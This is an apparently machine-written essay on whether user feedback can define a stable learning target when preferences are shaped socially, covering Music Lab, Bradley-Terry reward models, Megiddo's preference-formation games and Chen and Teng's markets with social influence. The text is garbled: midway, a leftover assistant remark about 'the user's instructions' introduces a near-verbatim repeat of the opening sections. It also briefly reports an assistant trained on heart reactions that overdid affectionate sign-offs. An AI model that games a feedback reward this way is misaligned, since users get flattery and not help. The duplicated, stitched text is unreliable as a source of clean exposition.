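# Socially influenced preferences as a target for learning from user feedback

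## What learning from user feedback assumes about preferences

Value learning means using people's behaviour or feedback to infer what an AI system should pursue. Recommender systems use clicks and star ratings, while developers of AI assistants use reaction buttons and side-by-side comparisons of two answers. The usual methods treat preferences as exogenous, meaning that people have them before the system starts operating and the system only has to discover them. However, economists have built models in which a person's preferences depend on what the people around her consume, or form together with her behaviour. If users' preferences are like that, it is less clear what a system that learns from feedback is estimating.

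In Music Lab, an online experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), a listener might see 48 songs by bands she has never heard of, each with the number of earlier visitors who downloaded it. If she picks a popular song, listens, and gives it four stars out of five, her rating may reflect the song itself, the download count she saw, or both.

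Perhaps she just liked the song, and the download count only brought it to her attention. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, favour this explanation for the downloads in the same experiment. They reproduced the overall results with a simulation in which popularity affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The downloads can therefore be explained without social influence on people's judgements of the songs, but such influence isn't ruled out, and star ratings could behave differently. It's also possible that she enjoyed the song more because other people were listening to it, that her taste changed, or that she thought it worth three stars and didn't want to be the odd one out. In a study of teenagers who rated music, participants changed their ratings 22% of the time after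 seeing how popular a song was, and 79% of those who changed moved towards the crowd, according to Scientific American. The ratings alone could not show whether they had changed their minds or were only going along. Berns, Noussair and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of the influence of popularity on adolescent ratings of music*, inferred from brain scans that anxiety about differing from others caused much of the change.

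### Utility and revealed preference

Economists describe what a person wants as a ranking of options. In the standard version, the ranking is complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C). *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) lays out this version before departing from it. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options she ranks higher. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for three songs describe the same preferences as 90, 7 and 0.

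Nobody can observe the ranking directly, so economists infer it from choices. Under this approach, called revealed preference, a listener who plays A when she could have played B reveals that she ranks A at least as high as B. The inference works only if her ranking stays the same. If she plays A over B on Monday and B over A on Friday, she may be indifferent, have made a mistake, or have changed her mind, and an observer can't tell which from those two choices alone.

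Revealed preferences can also differ from stated ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data on 1,396 people who first said how much seven attributes of AI answers, including factuality and safety, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never asked about, tracked the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of the seven attributes did. Still, people who prioritised an attribute favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. An engineer who optimises for ratings therefore gets some of what people say they want, plus whatever length and formatting they reward.

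### From clicks and comparisons to a reward function

A recommender that learns from clicks applies revealed preference on a large scale. It records what each user saw and clicked, estimates how likely she is to click each candidate item, shows her some of the items with high estimates, and adds her response to the record. If 12 in 100 listeners with similar histories click song A and 8 in 100 click song B, the recommender places A higher on the page, other things equal. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its total reward over time, so they are trained to maximise total clicks over many visits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that these systems generally equate the reward at each step with the user's engagement at that step.

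Meta has tried something close to this with its assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart reaction, which users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They used the prediction as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Too much optimisation for hearts produced an assistant that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. The reward model predicted hearts very well, and its average score across ten versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. But accurate prediction only requires that hearts follow a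 pattern, which they could do even if no settled preference lay behind them.

Comparisons are the other main source of feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the choices, while the system learned to score well on that function and produced new clips to compare. With language models, a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. A reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and developers then train the assistant to write high-scoring answers.

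The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. A gap of 2 would raise that to 88, and a gap of zero would lower it to 50. Training infers the gap from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to predict who will win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, in economic terms,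 the formula is a binary logit model of choice.

All of this assumes that there is an $r$ to recover. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that the comparisons are "assumed to be generated by some latent reward model". Its method trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the derivation starts from the same latent reward. The formula treats inconsistency in people's choices as noise around a function that stays fixed while they are choosing. The function's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so it doesn't take into account what other people thought of the answer.

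Suppose 73% of raters choose A when they see the two answers alone, but only 40% do when the screen also shows that thousands of people liked B. The formula puts A ahead by 1.0 when fitted to the first group and B ahead by 0.4 when fitted to the second. It puts A ahead by about 0.26 when fitted to an equal mix of the two. Each number is the correct fit to its data, but the last one depends on what share of raters the interface showed the likes to.

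Unstable answers don't refute the assumption on their own. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. That looks bad, and the sample is tiny. But raters with a perfectly constant $r$ would do exactly this if they had an 80% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer each time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The results in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) are harder to put down to noise. There, 404 people judged moral dilemmas about patients in at least three sessions, and the models fitted to a person's answers grew less alike as the time between sessions increased. Independent noise would cause as much disagreement after a day as after a month. (People might also repeat themselves because they remember a recent session, so even this isn't decisive.)

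### Three kinds of socially formed preference

The listener's four stars could come from any of three situations that people often run together.

A listener may have interdependent preferences, meaning a fixed utility function that takes other people's consumption as one of its arguments. Suppose she gets 3 units of utility from song A and 2 from song B, plus half a unit for each friend who plays the same song. Alone, she picks A. Once three friends play B, it is worth 3.5 to her and she switches, though her utility function hasn't changed. The computer scientist Nimrod Megiddo's models include neighbours' purchases in utility in this way. In principle, a learning system can account for such preferences simply by adding the friends' listening to the inputs of $r$.

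Alternatively, her ranking of the songs may itself shift when her social or personal state changes. Dietrich and List model this as a change in which properties are salient. In their example, a person choosing a cake ranks a sweet, unhealthy one above a healthy one that isn't sweet when she has only sweetness in mind, and reverses the ranking when she has only health in mind. A single stable rule for weighing combinations of properties generates both rankings. Illness or being in a crowd could change which properties are salient.

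A larger utility function that includes the state would give this case the same form as the one about the friends and their songs, but it would still leave open which state the person should judge from. Carroll and colleagues, whose dynamic-reward models let an AI system influence a person's reward function, consider this approach and find that it doesn't help much. I think the two cases differ in what the person can compare.

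The user's instructions require the section only, in the third person, so here is the complete section in its final form:

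## What learning from user feedback assumes about preferences

Value learning means using people's behaviour or feedback to infer what an AI system should pursue. Recommender systems use clicks and star ratings, and developers of AI assistants use reaction buttons and side-by-side comparisons of two answers. The usual methods treat preferences as exogenous, meaning that people have them before the system starts operating and the system only has to discover them. But economists have built models in which a person's preferences depend on what the people around her consume, or form together with her behaviour. If users' preferences are like that, it is less clear what a system is estimating when it learns from their feedback.

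*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, an online experiment in which listeners could see how many earlier visitors had downloaded each of 48 songs by unfamiliar bands. If a listener picks a popular song, listens to it, and gives it four stars out of five, her rating may reflect the download count as well as her own taste.

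Perhaps she just liked the song, and the download count only brought it to her attention. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, favour this reading for the downloads in the same experiment. They could reproduce the overall results with a simulation in which popularity affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Popularity may still have affected that decision, and star ratings could behave differently from downloads. She may also have enjoyed the song more because other people were listening to it, or her taste may have changed, or she may have thought it worth three stars and not wanted to be the odd one out. In a study of teenagers who rated music, participants changed their ratings 22% of the time after seeing how popular a song was, and 79% of those changes went towards the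 crowd, according to Scientific American. The ratings alone could not show whether the teenagers had changed their minds or were only conforming. From brain activity, Berns, Noussair and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of the influence of popularity on adolescent ratings of music*, inferred that anxiety about differing from others explained much of the effect.

### Utility and revealed preference

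Economists describe what a person wants as a ranking of options. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) lays out the standard version before departing from it. In that version, the ranking is complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C). A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options she ranks higher. Only the order matters here, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for three songs describe the same preferences as 90, 7 and 0.

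Nobody can observe a person's preference ranking directly, so economists infer it from choices, an approach called revealed preference. If a listener plays A when she could have played B, they infer that she ranks A at least as high as B. This inference assumes that her ranking stays the same. If she plays A over B on Monday and B over A on Friday, she may be indifferent, have made a mistake, or have changed her mind, and the two choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

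Revealed preferences can also differ from stated ones. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data on 1,396 people who first said how much seven attributes of AI answers, including factuality and safety, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never asked about, at least as strongly as with text-based measures of the seven attributes. Still, people who prioritised an attribute favoured answers from models that other participants considered strong on it. An engineer who optimises for ratings therefore gets some of what people say they want, plus whatever length and formatting they reward.

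### From clicks and comparisons to a reward function

A recommender that learns from clicks applies revealed preference on a large scale. It records what each user saw and clicked, estimates how likely she is to click each candidate item, shows her some of the high-scoring items, and adds her response to the record. If 12 in 100 listeners with similar histories click song A and 8 in 100 click song B, the recommender places A higher on the page, other things equal. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, a form of training that maximises total reward over time, in this case the number of clicks over many visits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that these systems generally equate the reward at each step with the user's engagement at that step.

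In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether an answer from Meta's assistant would receive a heart reaction, which users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They then used the prediction as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. When pushed too far, the training produced an assistant that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. But accurate prediction only requires that hearts follow a pattern, and they could do so even if users had no settled preference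 behind them.

Comparisons are the other main source of feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the choices, while the system trained to score well on that function and produced new clips to compare. With language models, a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. A reward model learns to give answers scores that predict these picks, and developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

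The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. A gap of 2 would raise that to 88, and a gap of zero would split the raters evenly. Training runs the calculation in reverse. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the formula is what economists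 call a binary logit model of choice.

All of this assumes that there is an $r$ to recover. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that an unobservable "latent reward model" generates the comparisons. Their method trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but its derivation starts from the same latent reward. If people choose inconsistently, the formula treats that as noise around a function that stays fixed while they are choosing. The function's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so it leaves out what other people thought of the answer.

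In an invented example, 73% of raters choose A when they see only the two answers, but 40% do when the screen also shows that thousands of people liked B. The formula puts A ahead by 1.0 when fitted to the first group and B ahead by 0.4 when fitted to the second. If the data comes equally from both groups, A leads by about 0.26. Each number is the correct fit to its data, but the last one depends on the share of raters to whom the interface showed the likes.

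Unstable answers don't refute the assumption on their own. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. That looks bad, and the sample is tiny. But raters with a perfectly constant $r$ would do exactly this if they had an 80% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer each time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The results in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) are harder to put down to noise. There, 404 people judged moral dilemmas about patients in at least three sessions, and the models fitted to a person's answers grew less alike as the time between sessions increased. Independent noise would cause as much disagreement after a day as after a month. (People might also repeat themselves because they remember a recent session, so even this isn't decisive.)

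### Three kinds of socially formed preference

The listener's four stars could come from any of three situations that people often run together.

A listener may have interdependent preferences, meaning a fixed utility function that includes other people's consumption as an argument. Suppose she gets 3 units of utility from song A and 2 from song B, plus half a unit for each friend who plays the same song. Alone, she picks A. Once three friends play B, it is worth 3.5 to her and she switches, although her utility function hasn't changed. The computer scientist Nimrod Megiddo's models, in which neighbours' purchases enter utility, are of this kind. In principle, a learning system can handle such preferences simply by adding the friends' listening to the inputs of $r$.

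Alternatively, her ranking of the songs may itself shift when her social or personal state changes. Dietrich and List model this as a change in which properties are salient to her. In their example, a person thinking only about sweetness ranks a sweet, unhealthy cake above a healthy one that isn't sweet, and she reverses the ranking when she is thinking only about health. A single stable rule for weighing combinations of properties produces both rankings. Being ill or being in a crowd could cause such a shift.

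Carroll and colleagues, whose dynamic-reward models let an AI system influence a person's reward function, find that it doesn't help much to treat this case like the friends and their songs by including the state in a larger utility function. That function still leaves open which state's judgment should count. The listener with friends can say whether she would rather have A alone or B in company, but someone who wants sweet cake in one mood and healthy cake in another may have no way to rank the two independently of mood.

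Finally, preferences and behaviour can determine each other. What a listener plays this month shapes what she will like next month, and her taste in turn shapes what she plays. Write $t$ for her taste and $b$ for her behaviour, with $b = f(t)$ and $t = g(b)$. A system that observes $b$ can't treat $t$ as a cause that $b$ doesn't affect, and must instead recover a pair that satisfies both equations. If recommendations affect what she plays, the system's own design is part of $f$. Preferences are endogenous when the process under study produces or changes them. For a music service, a taste that shifts because of its playlists is endogenous, but one that shifts because of an illness is not.

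### When is the target well-posed?

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and varies continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

Bradley-Terry fitting has some minor failures. If all 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, no finite gap between the two scores fits best, because a larger gap always fits better. Engineers can prevent this by penalising extreme scores. The scores are also never unique, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. This is harmless, since Rafailov and colleagues show that reward functions which differ only in this way lead to the same optimal assistant, and engineers can remove the ambiguity by fixing the average at zero. The thesis that value learning from user feedback has an ill-posed *target* is more serious, because it concerns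 the preferences themselves, but it is a conjecture. It extends Megiddo's models of games and markets to value learning, and that inference needs testing.

Learning from user feedback assumes that users have preferences that don't depend on the system trying to learn them. But a person might have no opinion and answer only because someone asked. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common when raters judge value-laden matters such as harmfulness, though they grant that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Or a person might have a real opinion that formed only through the process that recorded it. Salganik and colleagues described something like this when they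 concluded that, under social influence, markets "do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences".

Preferences are unique if the same people, with the same songs and the same system, could not have ended up with different ones. Differences that don't change any choice, like the added constant, don't count. Uniqueness fails if two sets of preferences that call for different recommendations could both fit the feedback, or could both sustain themselves among the same users.

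Continuity means that a small change, such as in a few ratings, one friendship or the order of a list, changes preferences only a little. A discontinuity is a jump in the preferences themselves that stays large however small the disturbance gets, so sensitivity alone does not violate continuity. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) contains an experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. When 10% of the votes were apathetic, two of three chatbots moved five places. This does not show a discontinuity, because 10% is not a small disturbance and ranks move in whole steps even when the underlying scores move smoothly.

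## Megiddo's games and markets where neighbours' purchases enter utility

Game theorists usually write down how each player ranks the possible outcomes and then work out what the players will do. In a short IBM research report, *Formation of Preferences and Strategical Analysis*, Megiddo (2001) argued that these two steps can't always be separated. In some games, players can't settle their own preferences without working out how everyone will play, which requires knowing everyone's preferences.

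### Preferences that depend on rejected offers

Megiddo starts from a simplified ultimatum game. With illustrative payoffs, a proposer can either end the game with $5 for each player or hand the decision to a responder. The responder then chooses between leaving both players with nothing and taking $1 while the proposer gets $9. If he looks only at the money, he takes the dollar. But he may be annoyed that the proposer turned down an equal split, and give up $1 to deny her $9. If she had instead turned down an outcome in which both of them lost $1, he would have no reason to punish her. His ranking of the available options can therefore depend on an option that is no longer available.

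Standard game theory can cope with this much. It treats "$9 and $1 after a refused equal split" as an outcome in its own right, and it lets the proposer be unsure what type of person she is facing. If she thinks the responder will punish her with probability $p$, she should hand him the decision only if

$$u_1(5,5) < p\,u_1(0,0) + (1-p)\,u_1(9,1),$$

where $u_1$ is her utility from the two payoffs. If she cares only about her own money, this becomes $5 < 9(1-p)$, so she takes the risk when $p$ is below 4/9. She might also value the $9 less if it comes with the responder's anger, in which case $u_1(9,1)$ has to reflect that too.

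A problem arises when the rejected option is itself a game. Suppose the proposer first chooses which of two games, L or R, the pair will play, and both contain real decisions. If she picks L, the responder judges whether her choice was generous or selfish by what would have happened in R. But what would have happened in R depends on how he would have felt about her picking R, which in turn depends on what would have happened in L. Backward induction, the usual method of solving a game from its last moves to its first, cannot start because each game has to be solved before the other.

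Megiddo's circle arises even if utility depends only on what people do. This differs from what economists call psychological games, where a player's utility depends on beliefs, such as what she thinks the other player expects of her. Beliefs can make the circle worse, though. In another of his examples, there are two objects, and a player lets someone else decide which of them gets the better one. She might be kind, she might be counting on his kindness, or she might just like letting him take part. His choice may depend on which of these he believes.

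### A fixed point of utilities and strategies

Megiddo proposes looking for utilities and strategies that are consistent with each other. Each player $i$'s basic principles restrict her to a set $U_i$ of plausible utility functions but don't determine which one she has. People may change their attitudes to one another once they see how others behave, so a utility revision map $\psi$ takes everyone's current utilities $u$ and strategies $\sigma$ and returns revised utilities. The revision depends on current utilities as well as strategies because the same action can look kind or unkind depending on what the person who took it seemed to want.

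For any fixed utilities there is also a well-known map $\nu_u$ that moves each player's strategy towards better replies. It leaves strategies unchanged exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing her own strategy alone. Putting the two maps together gives

$$\Phi(u,\sigma) = \big(\psi(u,\sigma),\ \nu_u(\sigma)\big).$$

A fixed point is a pair $(u,\sigma)$ that $\Phi$ leaves unchanged. At such a pair, the strategies are an equilibrium for the utilities, and the players have no reason to revise their utilities after seeing the strategies.

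Megiddo calls the existence of a fixed point "obvious" and gives no proof. The natural tool is Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from a non-empty, compact, convex set to itself. (Here, a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary, and a convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) The strategy sets meet these conditions because players can randomise in any proportions. Megiddo states that the utility sets are compact and that $\nu_u$ is continuous for fixed utilities. The theorem requires continuity in utilities and strategies together, which the usual Nash map satisfies. The argument also requires the utility sets to be convex and the revision map to be continuous, but he states neither.

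These technical details matter. Suppose Ann's gain from helping Bob is $a - \tfrac12$, where $a$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how warmly she feels towards him. Bob's gain from helping Ann is $b - \tfrac12$, where $b$ measures his warmth towards her in the same way. Ann likes people who help her, so $a$ is 1 if Bob helps at least half the time and 0 otherwise. Bob takes helpful people for granted, so $b$ is 0 if Ann helps at least half the time and 1 otherwise. If $a=1$, Ann helps, so $b=0$ and Bob doesn't help, which makes $a=0$. If $a=0$, Ann doesn't help, so $b=1$ and Bob helps, which makes $a=1$. There is therefore no fixed point.

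Now suppose attitudes change gradually, with $a$ equal to the share of the time Bob helps and $b$ equal to the share of the time Ann doesn't. Then $a=b=\tfrac12$ is an equilibrium, with each of them indifferent and helping half the time. This requires lukewarm attitudes to be plausible. If people can only love or hate each other, the utility set isn't convex and any change of attitude has to be a jump. So whether an equilibrium exists depends on the empirical question of whether people revise their attitudes smoothly, and someone who has just received an insulting offer may not.

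Even with the missing conditions added, requiring a fixed point does little to narrow down the players' utilities. If the revision map always returns the utilities it was given, every combination of plausible utilities is consistent, each with its own Nash equilibrium. Any prediction has to come from the revision map, and Megiddo doesn't specify one for any of his examples. He doesn't expect uniqueness either, since he begins his departure from standard theory by doubting that players have a unique preference order before they analyse the game.

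Nash equilibrium is also an awkward fit for the game with L and R. If the proposer picks L, nobody plays R, so Nash equilibrium barely restricts what the players would have done there. But the responder has to know this to judge the proposer's choice. A stricter concept that requires equilibrium play in every subgame would suit the example better, though it would need a separate argument that such an equilibrium exists.

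### Markets with an influence graph

Megiddo's report concerns players' attitudes to one another. It has no goods, prices or social network, so it isn't accurate to credit him with the models in which neighbours' purchases enter utility. Chen and Teng (2010) studied those models in *A Complexity View of Markets with Social Influence*. They say Megiddo's work inspired them, but they took the market model itself from earlier economic theory. In one of their examples, a phone is worth more to someone whose friends have the same phone, because calls between them are cheaper.

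In Chen and Teng's mathematical model, each trader has interdependent preferences and a utility function that never changes, although they describe traders who have to start analysing the market before they have fully formed their utilities. The utilities of Megiddo's players, by contrast, are endogenous. A trader's conditional preference, meaning her ranking of her own options for a given social environment, can still change as that environment changes.

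The market has $h$ divisible goods and $m$ traders. Trader $k$ arrives with a bundle $w_k$, sells it at prices $p$, and spends the money on a bundle $x_k$. Her utility $u_k(x_k, x_{-k})$ may depend on everyone else's bundles, $x_{-k}$, as well as her own. The influence graph has an arrow from trader $j$ to trader $k$ if $k$'s utility depends on $j$'s bundle. A market equilibrium is a set of prices and bundles where demand matches supply for every good and each trader has the best bundle she can afford, given the others' bundles.

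Chen and Teng work with two kinds of utility function. A linear influence utility is

$$u_k = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \big(c_{k,i} + f_{k,i}\big)\, x_{k,i},$$

where $c_{k,i}$ is what a unit of good $i$ is worth to her on its own and $f_{k,i}$ is a weighted sum of her neighbours' holdings, with no negative weights. Say a unit of phone service A is worth 0.5 to her and a unit of B is worth 0.6, and that each unit of A her friend holds adds 0.5 to the value of hers. If the friend has none and prices are equal, she buys B. If the friend has 0.4 units of A, a unit of A is worth 0.7 to her, and she buys A.

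With a threshold influence utility, neighbours affect how much of a good she can enjoy at full value:

$$u_k = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Big( c_{k,i}\,x_{k,i} + \min\big(0,\ f_{k,i} - d_{k,i}\,x_{k,i}\big)\Big).$$

Each unit is worth $c_{k,i}$ to the buyer up to the threshold $f_{k,i}/d_{k,i}$, and $c_{k,i}-d_{k,i}$ after that. With $c=0.8$, $d=0.5$ and $f=0.2$, the first 0.4 units are worth 0.8 per unit, and any beyond that are worth 0.3 per unit. If her neighbours' holdings double, the threshold doubles too.

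Both versions exclude snobs, who want a good less because their neighbours have it. The weighted sum is also an assumption. Root and Sadler (2026) show in *A Theory of Network Games Part I* that the corresponding property in games on networks is a constant rate of substitution between neighbours. If one close friend's purchase affects a person's choices as much as two acquaintances' purchases do, this must remain true however much everyone else buys.

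### When an equilibrium exists

Chen and Teng prove that a market with either kind of utility has an equilibrium under two conditions. First, every good must have at least one trader who always wants more of it. Second, there must be a chain from any trader to any other in which each trader owns some of a good that the next always wants more of. The second condition rules out a trader who ends up with no money because nobody wants her goods.

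The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that return a set of points instead of a single one. The extension matters because a trader may be indifferent between several bundles. Start from any proposed prices and bundles. The map sends them to every combination of the following:

- for each trader, a best affordable bundle at the proposed prices, with the other traders' proposed bundles held fixed;
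- prices that make the proposed total demand as expensive as possible, which puts the weight on goods in high demand.

Once the neighbours' bundles are fixed, each trader faces an ordinary problem without social influence. Any mixture of two best bundles is also a best bundle, which gives the map the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires. Chen and Teng first keep all prices above a small positive floor so that demand is well behaved. They then use the chain of arrows between traders to show that no price at a fixed point equals the floor, so demand must match supply. Unlike Megiddo, they write down the utilities, so they can check the theorem's conditions.

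The theorem doesn't establish that the equilibrium is unique, and some markets have several. For example, a market might have a big trader who values two goods equally and so keeps their prices equal, and two small traders who each value a good more when the other small trader has it. In equilibrium, the small traders could both buy only the first good, both buy only the second, or both buy equal amounts of each.

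Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, give conditions that do secure uniqueness in a related model. There, a person's effective consumption of good $s$ is

$$q_i^s = x_i^s + \phi^s \sum_j g_{ij}^s x_j^s,$$

where $g_{ij}^s$ is the strength of her link to person $j$, and her utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these amounts. A positive $\phi^s$ means that a neighbour's goods partly replace her own, as with a shared garden. A negative one means that they make her own seem smaller, so she wants more, as with smart clothes. An equilibrium exists if the negative effects aren't too strong. It is unique if all effects are small enough. With ten people who own equal shares of everything and links of strength 1 at most, existence needs $\phi^s$ above about $-0.011$, and the uniqueness condition needs it to lie between about $-0.009$ and $0.009$. Those are very weak influences.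 The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so stronger influence doesn't always break uniqueness, but the theorem gives no assurance there.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist if people prefer extremes to mixtures. *Large Economies with Social Types* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a market with no equilibrium, in which there are infinitely many people, each negligible on her own. Everyone starts with one unit of each of two goods and prefers specialising in one to having some of both. Each person compares herself with everyone whose location and education level are both no higher than hers. The more of a good this group consumes, the less she gains from having it, so she buys whichever good the group consumes less of. In equilibrium, every comparison group, however small, would therefore have to consume equal amounts of the two goods. That is possible only if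 almost every individual consumes equal amounts of both, which contradicts the preference for specialising.

An equilibrium exists again if people compare themselves by neighbourhood instead of exact location, because half of each neighbourhood can then buy one good and half the other without upsetting anybody's comparison. He and colleagues prove a general version using a condition they call social anonymity, which requires that the social types people respond to never fully identify individuals in any non-negligible part of the population. If the condition holds, every economy satisfying their other assumptions has an equilibrium. If it fails, some economy with those types has none, but others may still have one.

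Another way to ensure that an equilibrium exists is to assume convex preferences, under which a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. *Existence of Equilibria in Large Competitive Markets* (2025) gives an existence theorem for preferences that can depend on all consumers' choices, production and prices. The theorem relies on convexity, as He and colleagues point out.

### How hard an equilibrium is to find

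A proof that something exists may not give a practical way to find it. Computer scientists consider a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Chen and Teng show that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for both of their utility functions.

PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions are certain to exist but may be hard to find. Its model problem, End-of-Line, uses a graph in which every point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. The graph is too big to write down, but short programs compute the next and previous points from any point. The task is to find another end of a line, given one end. Another end must exist because a finite line can't have only one, but walking to it could take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time method for it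 would give one for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

Chen and Teng's main hardness result concerns markets with linear influence utilities. It holds even with only four goods and a planar influence graph, one that can be drawn without arrows crossing, in which each trader is linked to at most a fixed number of others. Linear markets without social influence can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the influence.

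The proof builds a market that imitates a two-player game. In the simpler version with two goods, each strategy in the game has its own trader, and the amount of the first good she buys represents the probability of that strategy. Other traders compare strategies. For example, one might buy the first good only if strategy 5 does better than strategy 2 against the opponent's play. Her purchase influences a chain of other traders, ending with the trader for strategy 2, who switches to the second good, so the probability of strategy 2 drops to almost zero. In any approximate equilibrium of the market, only strategies that do about as well as any other keep a noticeable probability, so the purchases correspond to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game.

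A large trader who values all goods equally keeps their prices almost equal. In the version with four goods, every price is very close to 1/4 in every approximate equilibrium. The hard part is therefore finding a set of purchases in which each trader is happy with her own, given her neighbours', rather than finding the prices. This makes the result more relevant to settings without prices than its origin in market theory suggests.

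The result for threshold utilities shows less about social influence, because markets where each unit of a good is worth less to a trader after a certain amount were already PPAD-hard without influence. Chen and Teng reproduce such a market by adding traders whose purchases hardly vary, which fixes the other traders' thresholds at the required values, so the influence is only nominal. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) shows that markets without influence are hard even when budgets are equal and utilities rise in a straight line and then go flat.

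Chen and Teng's main theorem allows an error of $m^{-16}$, which for 100 traders is $10^{-32}$. No real market is that exact, and the theorem leaves open whether a rough equilibrium would be easier to find. In markets without social influence, the answer depends on how rough the equilibrium is. Deligkas and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method that gives every buyer at least half the utility of her best affordable bundle. They also prove that getting every buyer within some small constant fraction of her best is PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. An OpenAI preprint has since reported a proof of the conjecture, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) mention in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

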